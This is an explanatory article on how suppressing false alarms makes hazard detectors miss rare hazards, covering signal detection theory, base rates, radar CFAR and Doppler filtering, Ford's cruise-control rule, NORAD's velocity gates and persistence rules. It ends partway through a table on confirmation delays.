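# How suppressing false alarms makes detectors miss rare hazards

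## How a detector trades missed hazards against false alarms

A hazard detector monitors a stream of inputs and raises an alarm, or acts, when one of them looks dangerous. Examples include air-defence radars, emergency brakes in cars, patient monitors and the classifiers that screen requests to language models. All of them also raise false alarms, which are alerts or actions when no hazard is present. Their makers have good reason to suppress these, because people soon lose patience with a detector that raises false alarms. But whatever suppresses false alarms can also suppress true ones, and a real hazard to which the system does not respond is called a miss. Deciding how many misses to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms is partly arithmetic, and the arithmetic is the same for a radar as for a classifier.

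Car radars can struggle to distinguish a car stopped on a motorway from a road sign on a gantry above the lane. A radar sends out radio waves and uses the delay of the echo to measure distance and the shift in its frequency (the Doppler effect) to measure closing speed. If the closing speed equals the car's own speed, the object ahead is standing still. The stopped car and the sign both produce the echo of a large, stationary metal object straight ahead. They differ in height, which car radars have traditionally measured poorly. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, attribute the difficulty to the sensor's small vertical opening angle, which makes it hard to work out whether a car could drive underneath an object. They also cite test data from the company comma.ai, in which overhead structures triggered two of ten emergency-braking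 events where the driver had not intervened. Ten events is a tiny sample, but it shows that the confusion happens on real roads.

The shape of the road can make false alarms more likely. When a sign stands on a rise, or the road dips under a bridge, the geometry "often looks like a collision course", according to a Tesla statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016). By the time the car is close and the road's pitch changes, it is too late to brake.

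Engineers have since worked on the height problem. *RadarXFormer* (2026) explains that older car radars cannot resolve elevation because their antennas sit in a horizontal row, while newer "4D" radars add a vertical array. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats well-resolved elevation as the key capability of the new type. Other researchers estimate height with simpler hardware. *FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections* (2023) used the ripple that appears in an echo when part of it bounces off the road, and tested this on a reflector at heights up to 2.5 metres. Still, most automotive radars favour horizontal over vertical resolution, according to *Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2025). The radar in many cars therefore still has trouble telling the stopped car from the sign,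 and someone has to decide what the car should do about an echo that could be either.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A detector usually reduces its evidence to a single score, which tends to be higher when a hazard is present, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Scores are noisy, so some harmless inputs score higher than some hazards, and no threshold separates the two perfectly. Two rates describe how a threshold performs. Recall is the share of hazards that trigger an alarm, or one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that trigger one.

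Signal detection theory, the mathematics of this choice, came out of radar and sonar. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, connect its basic terms "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" to the Second World War, when crews had to decide whether to drop a depth charge on what might be an enemy submarine. In 1947 and 1948, J. I. Marcum worked out the probability that a radar detects an echo of a given strength against noise, in two papers that Fehlner, writing later on the same problem, called definitive. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, then treated the general problem of an observer who sees a varying voltage and must decide whether its source is noise alone or signal plus noise. They asked which method is best and what receiver would carry it out. Birdsall and Peterson worked in the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group,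 where colleagues soon applied the theory to human hearing (Acoustics Today, 2021). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces part of the idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that sensations are noisy measurements, so the lighter of two weights will sometimes feel heavier.

A plain accuracy figure mixes up how well the scores distinguish hazards from harmless inputs with where the threshold sits. The theory's main use is to separate the two. The encyclopedia illustrates this with two invented people who are tested on which faces they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to know half of the new ones. If the strength of memory follows a bell curve for each group of faces, with equal spread, the curves lie two standard deviations apart for both people, so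 their memories are equally good and the second person just says "yes" more readily. Yet averaged over old and new faces, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, which makes the first person's memory look better.

The distance between the two bell curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"). For a detector with a given d′, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from so high that nothing triggers an alarm to so low that everything does. It shows every combination of the two rates that the detector can achieve. The two people in the memory test are at different points on the same ROC curve.

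Changing only the threshold moves a detector along its curve, so reducing false alarms increases misses or, on a flat stretch, leaves them unchanged. Reducing both requires better evidence, which gives the detector a different curve. *Monostatic Waveform-Domain Passive Radar for Detection and Localization* shows this effect in a simulated radar. As the signal grew stronger relative to the noise, the whole curve moved towards the upper left corner, with more detections at the same false-alarm rate.

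### Why rarity makes false alarms dominate

The share of alarms that are true depends not only on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate but also on the base rate, meaning how often the hazard occurs among all inputs. Suppose one input in 100,000 is a hazard and the detector correctly passes 99.9% of harmless inputs, so its false-alarm rate is 0.1%. For every hazard there are 99,999 harmless inputs, and the detector raises false alarms on about 100 of them. Even if it catches every hazard, about 99% of its alarms are false.

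In general, with base rate p, recall R and false-alarm rate F, the share of alarms that are true is

R·p / (R·p + F·(1 − p)).

When p is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so improving recall barely helps. In the example, doubling recall from 50% to 100% raises the share of true alarms from about 0.5% to about 1%. For half the alarms to be true at full recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000.

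When hazards are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones, a problem computer security met early. Course slides from UBC (2012) cite Axelsson's figures for intrusion detection: a million audit records a day, one or two intrusions, ten records per intrusion, and one security officer to handle the alarms. On a day with two intrusions, 20 of the million records belong to an attack, while a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Car collisions are also rare, and *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* notes that only a small proportion of warnings will come before a real collision, even when the warning system has high recall and a low false-alarm rate.

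How often a detector gives false alarms in use depends on what counts as one input. A sensor that makes ten independent decisions a second, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision, gives a false alarm about every 100 seconds. A rate that looks excellent in a test report can therefore be intolerable on the road, so makers of these systems push for rates that seem far lower than necessary.

### The cost-optimal rule

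How low the false-alarm rate should go depends on what the two errors cost. Say a detector has produced a score x. If it raises an alarm, the expected cost is the probability that there is no hazard, given x, times the cost of a false alarm. If it stays silent, the expected cost is the probability that there is a hazard, given x, times the cost of a miss. It should raise the alarm when silence is the more expensive choice. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a score given a hazard into the probability of a hazard given a score, converts this comparison into the standard rule. Raise an alarm when

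p(x | hazard) / p(x | no hazard) > [P(no hazard) / P(hazard)] × [cost of false alarm / cost of miss].

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely this score is if a hazard is present than if none is. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives a slightly more general version with a separate value for each of the four outcomes (hit, miss, false alarm, correct silence). It reduces to the form above if each error is measured by how much worse it is than the correct response in the same situation.

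If one input in 100,000 is a hazard and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio has to exceed about 100,000 before an alarm is worthwhile. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold falls to 100. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, the threshold falls to 1, and the detector should sound as soon as the score is more probable with a hazard present than without one. At that point the chance of a hazard is still only about 1 in 100,000, but a miss is bad enough to justify the alarm. The threshold rises as hazards become rarer and falls as misses become more harmful. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener, for whom bombs are extremely rare and missing one is disastrous. He adds that people seem to be poor at finding the best threshold when the odds are this lopsided.

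Car makers apply the part of the rule about how much harm each error does when they give one detector two thresholds. Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E has both forward collision warning (FCW), which chimes and shows a message, and automatic emergency braking (AEB). AEB demands more certainty because needless hard braking can cause a crash, whereas a needless chime is only annoying. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the two functions responded differently in a March 2024 crash in Philadelphia, one of two crashes examined in its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A Mach-E in hands-free mode struck a stationary car at 72 mph, and two people died. According to the car's data, its combined camera and radar system detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact but did not request braking, because it had low confidence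 that the car was a threat. It did request a warning in the last 0.2 seconds. The NTSB thought that the detection most likely came from radar alone, and that the system may not have treated radar alone as enough for braking because false alarms are a greater concern there. At 72 mph the Mach-E would cover about 13 metres in 0.4 seconds, so braking at that point could have done very little.

The rule requires the base rate, both costs, and the distribution of scores that hazards produce. For a rare hazard all of these are uncertain, and choosing a threshold in practice is largely a matter of coping with that uncertainty. The rule also reduces to a simple threshold only if the likelihood ratio keeps rising with the score. Ashby and Wenger show that this can fail if hazards produce more widely spread scores than harmless inputs do. A very low score can then also be evidence of a hazard, and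 a detector that alarms only on high scores will ignore that evidence.

The rule does not guarantee that the detector will catch rare hazards. If a hazard is rare enough, hard enough to recognise and does little enough harm, the best policy is to miss it. A miss therefore does not by itself prove that anyone set the threshold badly.

### Two kinds of hazard under one threshold

So far, all hazards have come from one population whose scores follow a single bell curve. But some kinds of real hazard are easier to detect than others. The invented example below has two kinds.

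Harmless inputs have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Most hazards (99%) are a common kind that the detector recognises easily, with scores N(5,1). The other 1% are a rare kind that looks more like the harmless inputs, with scores N(2,1). For a car, the common kind might be a vehicle slowing down ahead, and the rare kind a vehicle standing still in a fast lane. The team running the detector finds too many false alarms, so it raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09.

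| | Threshold 2.33 | Threshold 3.09 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Recall, common kind | 99.6% | 97.2% |
| Recall, rare kind | 37% | 14% |
| Recall, all hazards | 99.0% | 96.4% |

Each figure is the area under a bell curve to the right of the threshold. The old threshold is 0.33 standard deviations above the mean for the rare kind, so 37% of that curve lies to its right. The new threshold is 1.09 standard deviations above the mean, which leaves 14%. For the common kind, both thresholds are far below the mean, where the curve is thin, so raising the threshold removes little area. Overall recall is the weighted average, 0.99 × 97.2% + 0.01 × 14% = 96.4%.

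At the new threshold, the detector misses nearly two thirds of the rare hazards it used to catch, yet the change looks like a good trade on the numbers a team would normally check. At one hazard per 100,000 inputs, false alarms fall from about 1,000 per hazard to about 100, and overall recall drops by less than three percentage points. The loss isn't visible in overall recall because rare hazards carry only 1% of the weight. Even if the detector caught no rare hazards at the new threshold, overall recall would still be 96.2%.

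A small test set makes the loss even harder to see. A set of 1,000 hazards would contain about ten of the rare kind. The detector would catch about four of them before the change and one or two after it, and that difference is easy to attribute to chance. A set of 100 hazards has a better than one-in-three chance of containing no rare ones.

In the example, the added misses of the common kind may matter more than those of the rare kind. For every 100,000 hazards, the higher threshold adds about 2,400 misses of the common kind and only about 230 of the rare kind. If every miss does the same harm, the common kind accounts for most of the added harm, and overall recall is the right measure to watch. The rare kind accounts for most of it only if missing a rare hazard does more than about ten times as much harm as missing a common one. That can easily be true. A car that fails to react to a stopped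 vehicle hits it at full speed, while one that fails to react to a slowing vehicle hits it at the difference between their speeds. But the difference in harm has to be argued for each hazard, because overall recall doesn't measure it.

Researchers in medical imaging have found the same pattern in real classifiers. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of cases that affect a model's performance. It reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, and notes that large subsets can dominate overall recall and the area under the ROC curve, another common summary measure. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) separates two causes. Some subclasses are inherently harder because they resemble the opposite class, and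 some are so small that training for good average performance neglects them. Both apply to the rare hazards in the example, which a higher threshold tends to miss because they resemble harmless inputs, and which are too few for those misses to change the average much.

The table can show the rare kind on its own line only because the example labels it. Real data may not have such labels. According to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), the standard practice is to compare performance across recorded attributes such as a patient's age or sex. These attributes may not correspond to the kind of case that the detector misses.

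### Four ways to suppress an alarm

Suppression is anything that stops a detection from becoming an alarm or an action. Its simplest form is raising the threshold. Three other forms are widely used, and they remove different things.

A designer can make the detector sound only if a detection persists. Suppose the detector above needs two scores in a row above its original threshold of 2.33. If the two looks are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and recall on the rare kind falls from 37% to 14%. This is a better trade than raising the threshold, with the same loss on the rare kind but a tenth of the false alarms, because a second look adds new evidence. In practice the looks are probably not fully independent, since an overhead sign, for example, sends back much the same echo each time. Waiting also delays the response, and a car at 70 mph covers about 16 metres in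 half a second. Waiting is more attractive where time is less pressing, and *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is so costly when attackers are rare.

Retraining applies to detectors that learn their scores from examples. Developers collect inputs that caused false alarms, label them harmless and train the model again. The threshold can stay the same because retraining changes the scores. At best, the model learns a real difference between hazards and their harmless look-alikes, which improves the whole ROC curve. But it can also learn to give low scores to anything that looks like those inputs. If retraining shifted the rare hazards in the example from a mean of 2 to a mean of 1, recall on them at the original threshold would drop from 37% to 9% without any change in the detector's settings.

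An exclusion rule discards a whole kind of input, however strong the evidence for it. Ford's adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, has a clear one. The NTSB reports that Ford designed ACC so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for stationary vehicles, even when the sensors have detected them. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never detected the vehicle moving. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the same rule but puts the limit at 62 mph. Ford chose the rule because signs, overpasses and bridge abutments can be mistaken for stopped vehicles, and sudden braking for no cause endangers the traffic behind.

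Unlike the other methods, an exclusion rule reduces recall on the excluded kind of hazard to zero, however strong the evidence. Even a high threshold still detects a hazard with strong enough evidence, and a waiting rule detects it late. If better sensors raised the mean score of the rare hazards in the example from 2 to 4, recall on them at the threshold of 3.09 would rise from 14% to 82%, but under an exclusion rule it would stay at zero.

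Ignoring a kind of input loses nothing if the sensor can never produce strong enough evidence from it to meet the cost-optimal threshold. A very high threshold would then have the same effect. The Mach-E also comes close to this case. Its emergency braking relies on a confidence threshold rather than a speed above which it must ignore stopped vehicles, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such systems to reach sufficient confidence about a stationary target at high speed and at night.

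Such a rule causes problems when the evidence improves but the rule doesn't adjust for it. Ford justified its cruise-control rule by the poor quality of detections at long range, but the rule depends on the car's speed. At 70 mph, the cruise control ignores a stopped vehicle at 200 metres, where the detection is doubtful, and still ignores it at 80 metres, where it may be unmistakable. Even with a new radar that measures height and could tell the stopped car from the sign, the cruise control would not slow for the car until someone removed the rule.

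## How radar filters out clutter, and which targets go with it

A radar discards most of what it receives before any rule like Ford's applies. Most of what it discards is clutter, echoes from things the operator does not care about, such as ground, rain, birds and bridges. Clutter can be more than 50 decibels stronger than the target, or over 100,000 times as powerful, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Introduction to Radar Systems*. Engineers mostly remove clutter by comparing each echo with its surroundings and by sorting echoes by speed, but both methods also remove some real targets.

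### A threshold that follows the noise

A fixed threshold works only while the background stays the same. A threshold set for one false alarm in a million decisions produces one in a thousand if the noise power doubles, according to the formula in Purdue University's *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection*.

Constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detection avoids this by measuring the background on the spot. The radar divides distance into short steps, or range cells, and records the power in each. To test one cell, it averages the power in N nearby cells, usually skipping the closest ones because a target's own echo can spill into them. It then multiplies the average by

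α = N(Pfa^(−1/N) − 1),

where Pfa is the desired false-alarm rate, and reports a target if the tested cell is stronger than the result.

The formula comes from a simple model in which the noise power in each cell follows an exponential distribution with mean μ. Noise then exceeds a level x with probability e^(−x/μ). If the threshold is T times the sum of the N neighbours, averaging this probability over the neighbours' possible values gives a false-alarm rate of (1 + T)^(−N). This rate doesn't depend on μ, so it is the same in strong noise as in weak noise. Solving for T, and multiplying by N because the radar uses an average instead of a sum, gives α.

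With 16 neighbours and a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁶, α is 21.94, so a cell must be about 22 times as strong as its surroundings to count as a detection. Take a target whose echo is on average 100 times as strong as the noise (20 dB) and fluctuates between looks, as an aircraft's does when its angle to the radar changes. The chance of detecting it is (1 + T/(1 + S))^(−N), where N is the number of neighbours, T is α/N and S is the signal-to-noise ratio of 100, which gives about 81%. If the noise level were known perfectly, the chance would be 87%, so estimating the noise from 16 samples lowers it by six percentage points. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (Weinberg, 2017) explains that engineers accept such a loss because an unpredictable false-alarm rate can confuse operators and lead them to miss real targets as well.

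### When one target hides another

The calculation assumes that the neighbouring cells contain only noise. If one of them contains a second target, equally strong on average, the radar counts its echo as background. The average threshold rises from 22 to about 159 times the noise, which is more than the typical strength of the target under test. This effect, called masking, cuts the chance of detection from 81% to about 34%. If the neighbour is ten times as strong as the target, the chance falls to about 6%.

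Masking is worse for targets whose echoes don't fluctuate. If the threshold is 21.94 times the average power of 16 neighbouring cells, a second target in one of those cells raises it by 21.94/16, or 1.37, times that target's own power. Two equally strong, steady targets therefore hide each other however strong they are. Rohling (1983), in *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations*, points out that fluctuation helps because one echo is sometimes much stronger than the other.

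Near the edge of a rain shower, a radar can miss targets in the clear air and raise false alarms in the rain. Suppose the rain echo is ten times as strong as the noise and fills the eight neighbours on one side of the tested cell. If that cell is in clear air, the rain raises its threshold and the chance of detecting the 20 dB target falls to 32%. If the cell is just inside the shower, its eight clear neighbours make the threshold too low for rain, and the false-alarm rate rises from one in a million to about one in 2,800.

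Engineers have designed variants to reduce these problems. Greatest-of CFAR averages the neighbours on each side separately and uses the higher average, while smallest-of CFAR uses the lower one. Rohling's ordered-statistic CFAR ranks the neighbours by power and takes the power of one, such as the twelfth of 16, as the noise estimate. A strong neighbour then ranks at the top, so its exact strength doesn't affect the estimate. The table shows results from the same model for all four methods, each set to one false alarm in a million in uniform noise.

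| Method | Detection, target alone | Detection, equal target in one neighbouring cell | Detection just outside rain | False alarms just inside rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell-averaging | 81% | 34% | 32% | 1 in 2,800 |
| Greatest-of | 80% | 25% | 18% | 1 in 19,000 |
| Smallest-of | 72% | 67% | 67% | 1 in 28 |
| Ordered-statistic (12th of 16) | 77% | 74% | 31% | about 1 in 1,000 |

Greatest-of has the fewest false alarms inside the rain, but it is the most likely to miss a target near the rain or near another target. Smallest-of has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It also needs a multiplier nearly twice as high as plain averaging, so it detects fewer lone targets. *A Low-Complexity Radar Detector Outperforming OS-CFAR for Indoor Drone Obstacle Avoidance* (2021) describes the same trade-off and reports that outdoor car radars widely use the ordered-statistic method because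 it handles several targets well.

That tolerance has a limit. Levanon's formulas in *Detection Loss Due to Interfering Targets in Ordered Statistics CFAR* (1988) give 74% detection in the example with one very strong neighbour, and about 54% with four. With five, one of their echoes would rank twelfth, and the radar would use it as the noise estimate. If all five were as strong as the tested target, detection would drop below 20%. The ordered-statistic method also needs a slightly stronger signal, by 0.93 dB (about 24% more power) with 16 neighbours according to Rohling, though he notes that it can use a larger window to compensate.

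Sources disagree about how well it handles clutter edges. Purdue University rates it "good", while *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018) finds that its performance degrades. In Weinberg's simulation, it controlled false alarms about as well as plain averaging. It does somewhat worse than averaging in the table, but this depends on the rank. A higher rank would give fewer false alarms inside the rain but tolerate fewer neighbouring targets.

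Ranking also fails when one object contaminates many cells. In an experiment in *Reliable Clutter Suppression for Slow-Moving Weak Target Radar Detection* (2025), the echo of a strong stationary object smeared across the radar's map of distance and speed. A slow target nearby was 17 dB above the background, but cell-averaging and ordered-statistic CFAR each missed it in all ten scans. Researchers are still proposing detectors for contaminated cells, such as the one in *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025).

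### Removing whatever stands still

A hill can return a far stronger echo than an aircraft, so no threshold on strength will remove the hill and keep the aircraft. But the hill doesn't move, so its echoes are identical and cancel out when moving-target indication (MTI) subtracts each pulse's echo from the previous one. An aircraft's distance changes between pulses, which shifts the phase of its echo, so part of the echo remains.

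The result is a notch in the radar's response at zero speed, where it detects nothing. Unfortunately, the notch repeats at higher speeds. If a target moves exactly half a wavelength between pulses, the round trip changes by a whole wavelength. The echo comes back in the same phase as before and cancels just as the hill's does. These blind speeds are

v = nλ·PRF/2, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where λ is the wavelength and PRF is the pulse repetition frequency, the number of pulses per second. USAFA ECE's *Doppler & MTI*, a course reading from the US Air Force Academy, works through an example with a wavelength of 3 cm and 1,000 pulses per second. The first blind speeds are 15, 30 and 45 metres per second (54, 108 and 162 km/h), which are ordinary speeds for vehicles and some aircraft.

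At 10,000 pulses per second, the first blind speed rises to 150 metres per second. But echoes then have less time to return before the next pulse leaves, so the distance the radar can measure without ambiguity shrinks from 150 km to 15 km. Radars can also vary the time between pulses, so that a speed that is blind at one spacing is visible at another. MIT Lincoln Laboratory notes that this leaves only a much higher blind speed.

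Neither change helps with very slow targets, and a faster pulse rate makes them harder to see because they move less between pulses. As a fraction of the best case, the echo power that survives the subtraction is sin²(2πv/(λ·PRF)). A target moving at 1 metre per second keeps about 4% of its power at 1,000 pulses per second, but only 0.04% at 10,000.

Designers sometimes widen the notch because real clutter moves, as when trees sway or rain drifts. Combining three pulses instead of two removes more of this clutter but cuts the slow target's 4% to about 0.2%.

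The minimum detectable speed is the lowest speed at which enough of the echo survives to pass the CFAR threshold. It depends on the target, so a large aircraft may be visible at a speed where a small drone is not. It also depends on direction, because only motion towards or away from the radar changes the phase. An aircraft crossing the beam at 250 metres per second can briefly have almost no speed towards or away from the radar and fall into the notch.

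Later radars reduce this loss. Pulse-Doppler radars collect many pulses and sort the echoes into narrow speed bands, which separates slow targets from clutter more finely. One design, the Moving Target Detector, also keeps a zero-speed band and uses a stored map of the usual clutter. But a later stage rejects birds and road traffic partly by their speed, so a slow aircraft that gets through the first filter could still be lost.

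### Why a stopped car looks like a bridge

A stopped car, a bridge and a manhole cover straight ahead all approach the radar at almost the same speed, so a Doppler filter that removes the bridge and the manhole cover also removes the stopped car.

A moving car approaches an overhead bridge very slightly more slowly than it approaches a stopped car, because an object at an angle ε above the direction of travel closes at v·cos ε, where v is the moving car's speed. If the radar is 0.5 metres above the road and the bridge is 5.5 metres above it, the bridge is only about 2° above the radar's line of travel at a distance of 150 metres. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the difference in closing speed is just 1.7 centimetres per second.

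Laribi, Hahn and colleagues (2017), in *A New Height-Estimation Method Using FMCW Radar Doppler Beam Sharpening*, used this difference at shorter range. They drove three times towards a gate with its lower edge 4.5 metres above the ground, at 11 to 13 metres per second, and estimated its height at distances from 64 down to 19 metres. The typical error in each run was between 0.26 and 0.8 metres, small enough to tell that a car can pass underneath. But they measured the car's speed with a dedicated instrument, and in the motorway example, an error of 0.06% in that speed would be as large as the whole difference between the bridge and the stopped car. A car at 30 metres per second also covers 64 metres in about two seconds, which leaves little time to brake.

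The ripple from road reflections is another clue to height. *FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections* cites earlier work by Diewald and colleagues, who used the ripple to tell bridges from stationary vehicles. However, the method works only between a minimum and a maximum distance, which the paper derives.

Measuring the angle directly would be simpler, but it requires fine vertical resolution. Keysight's *How Automotive Radars Are Advancing Safety Features* puts the angular resolution of traditional car radars at about 5°, though it doesn't distinguish horizontal from vertical. At 150 metres, 5° covers a height of 13 metres, enough to include the manhole cover, the stopped car and the bridge. A radar can often locate a single echo more precisely, but the hardest case is a car stopped under a bridge, because the two have the same distance and closing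 speed and their echoes blend. Ford's cruise-control rule, which features in investigations of crashes into stopped vehicles, is one response to this ambiguity.

### What 4D radar changes

The newer 4D radars, which also measure elevation, have an angular resolution of about 0.5°, according to Keysight. At a range of 150 metres, that corresponds to 1.3 metres, which in principle is fine enough to separate a bridge from a car beneath it.

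Under controlled conditions, radar can measure height to within a centimetre. *Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar* describes a test in which reflectors mounted at 33 and 63 centimetres were measured at 33.9 and 62.8 centimetres. But the test took place in a chamber, with strong reflectors and a radar that slid along a rail to imitate an antenna one metre long. Measuring the height of a bridge from a car approaching at speed is much harder. *4D-CAAL* (2026) notes that errors in measured angles produce uneven errors in position. An error of half a degree amounts to about 26 centimetres of height at 30 metres, but 1.3 metres at 150 metres.

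Elevation also doesn't identify the type of object. *Refining Roadside 4D Radar Vehicle Classification Using Point-Cloud Dispersion* (2026) compared a roadside 4D radar with a stereo camera in real city traffic and found that the radar often confused cars with motorcycles. The paper attributes the general difficulty of classifying vehicles by radar to sparse, noisy points, particularly at longer range. This matters less for braking than it might seem, since a car should stop for either vehicle, and height is more useful than vehicle type for determining whether an object is in the car's path.

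The points are sparse partly because 4D radars still filter their data. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* describes how CFAR, further filtering and clustering reduce a dense measurement to a small set of points. A 4D radar that uses conventional CFAR can therefore still lose a weak echo next to a strong one before its better elevation measurement can help. The review describes learned versions of CFAR and clutter suppression as still developing rapidly, while conventional processing is mature.

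### NORAD's velocity gates

Air-defence radars also filter by speed, and in 2023 their operators changed the filter after a Chinese balloon crossed North America. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is a joint US-Canadian command that watches for threats from the air. According to the Heritage Foundation's *NORAD's Surveillance Capabilities and Responsiveness Are Sound*, the radars covering the lower 48 states can detect targets moving at 25 to 3,000 knots, and operators can set a minimum speed, known as a velocity gate. FlightGlobal reports that the radars also filter by size and altitude to stop wildlife and clouds from triggering alerts.

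In April 2015, a man flew a gyrocopter from Gettysburg to the lawn of the US Capitol. Michael Huerta, then head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress that air traffic controllers' screens filter out most of the small dots from objects without a transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft. He argued that controllers could not do their jobs otherwise. An analyst who already knew roughly when and where the gyrocopter had taken off later found it in the unfiltered data. Its dot had appeared only intermittently and looked like all the other dots that weren't aircraft, so showing controllers everything would probably not have exposed the flight. Huerta (2015), in *Before the House Government Oversight and Reform Committee*, also explained that the Defense Department received the unfiltered data and applied its own filters.

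The balloon was a clearer case of a filter hiding a target that the radars could detect. It flew very slowly at about 65,000 feet. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, later told NBC News that the radars could see such a balloon but "we were filtering out that data", according to an unofficial copy of the interview, NBC News Clone's *Chinese spy balloon exposed gaps in U.S. ability to detect threats*. NORAD did find this balloon in late January 2023, and a fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. But VanHerck also said that NORAD had missed four earlier Chinese balloons, according to Task & Purpose's *How balloon encounters revealed gaps in NORAD's warning system* (2023). The filters may not fully explain those misses, since the northern radar chain dates from 1986 to 1992 and has other weaknesses.

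VanHerck said he had known about the Chinese balloon programme since August 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but NORAD reanalysed its data and adjusted the filter only after the 2023 balloon. The change let it pick up slower objects with weaker echoes. NORAD could do this quickly, without waiting for new equipment, because the radars were already receiving those echoes.

New contacts soon followed, and US fighters shot down three objects in three days, off Alaska on 10 February, over Canada's Yukon on 11 February and over Lake Huron on 12 February. Some of these detections were marginal, including that of the Lake Huron object. At a Department of Defense briefing on 12 February 2023, VanHerck said that radar operators had first noticed a contact over Canada the previous afternoon. F-15s went to investigate but couldn't find it, and then the operators lost it too. Hours later,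 an intermittent contact appeared further east, and VanHerck thought it was probably the same object.

The gates probably contributed to these detections, but NORAD changed more than the gates. Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, NORAD's deputy commander, told Canadian MPs in testimony on openparliament.ca that the adjustment "probably" made the later detections possible. At the Pentagon briefing, assistant defence secretary Melissa Dalton said only that the radar changes "may at least partly explain" the increase, and VanHerck added that people were also on heightened alert. White House spokesman John Kirby said in DefenseScoop's *NORAD adjusts radar 'gates' to sharpen detection of anomalous objects* (2023) that officials were seeing more partly because they were looking for more. It's hard to separate the effect of the gates from that of closer attention without a period in which only the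 gates changed.

Pelletier told the MPs that opening the gates brought a risk of more false contacts, from birds or even dust in the wind. He added, "That happens", but gave no figures. Even with the old settings, NORAD had sent fighters after contacts that may have been birds or weather.

The three objects were real, so the radar alerts were correct, but they may have been nuisance alarms, meaning correct alerts that call for no action. President Biden said on 16 February that the objects were "most likely" balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or researchers. Nobody recovered any debris to confirm this. If he was right, the US military fired missiles at three harmless balloons that it might previously have filtered out. Still, Dalton said that the objects flew at altitudes where they could endanger civilian aircraft, so they may have been worth detecting anyway.

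## Waiting for confirmation before acting

A detection that gets through a sensor's filters can still be false, so many systems wait for confirmation before they act on it. Confirmation can come from later frames of the same sensor or from a second sensor. How much either helps depends on whether the second reading can repeat the first one's error.

### Detections that have to persist

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after m detections in n consecutive frames, where a frame is one image or one radar scan. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) uses a standard version to confirm radar tracks, which are series of detections that the software attributes to one object. A track starts when three of four consecutive scans contain a matching detection. If too few scans do, for example two detections followed by two misses, the radar clears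 its record and starts again. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) applies a similar rule to video, discarding detection sequences shorter than five consecutive frames as likely false alarms.

Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame and detects an easy object in 90% of frames and a hard one in 40%. If the frames are independent, requiring three detections in a row cubes each of these rates. The false-alarm rate falls to one in a million, recall on the easy object to 73%, and recall on the hard object to 6%.

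For m detections in n frames, the chance is

P = Σ C(n,k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(n−k), summed from k = m to n,

where p is the single-frame chance and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of n. Three of four gives about four false alarms in a million, with recall of 95% on the easy object and 18% on the hard one. The fourth frame makes room for one miss. That helps because detectors sometimes lose an object for a single frame between two good detections, a fault that *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines.

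These percentages apply to one short window. A stopped car stays in view for longer, so the detector gets more chances and the rule mostly delays detection. The table shows the average wait at ten frames a second and, in brackets, how far a car travels in that time at 40 mph.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average wait, easy object | Average wait, hard object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
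| Any single detection | 10 seconds | 0.11 s (2 m) | 0.25 s (4 m) |
| Three of four | 9.5 hours | 0.34 s (6 m) | 1.4 s (25 m) |
| Three in a row | 28 hours | 0.37 s (7 m) | 2.4 s (44 m) |

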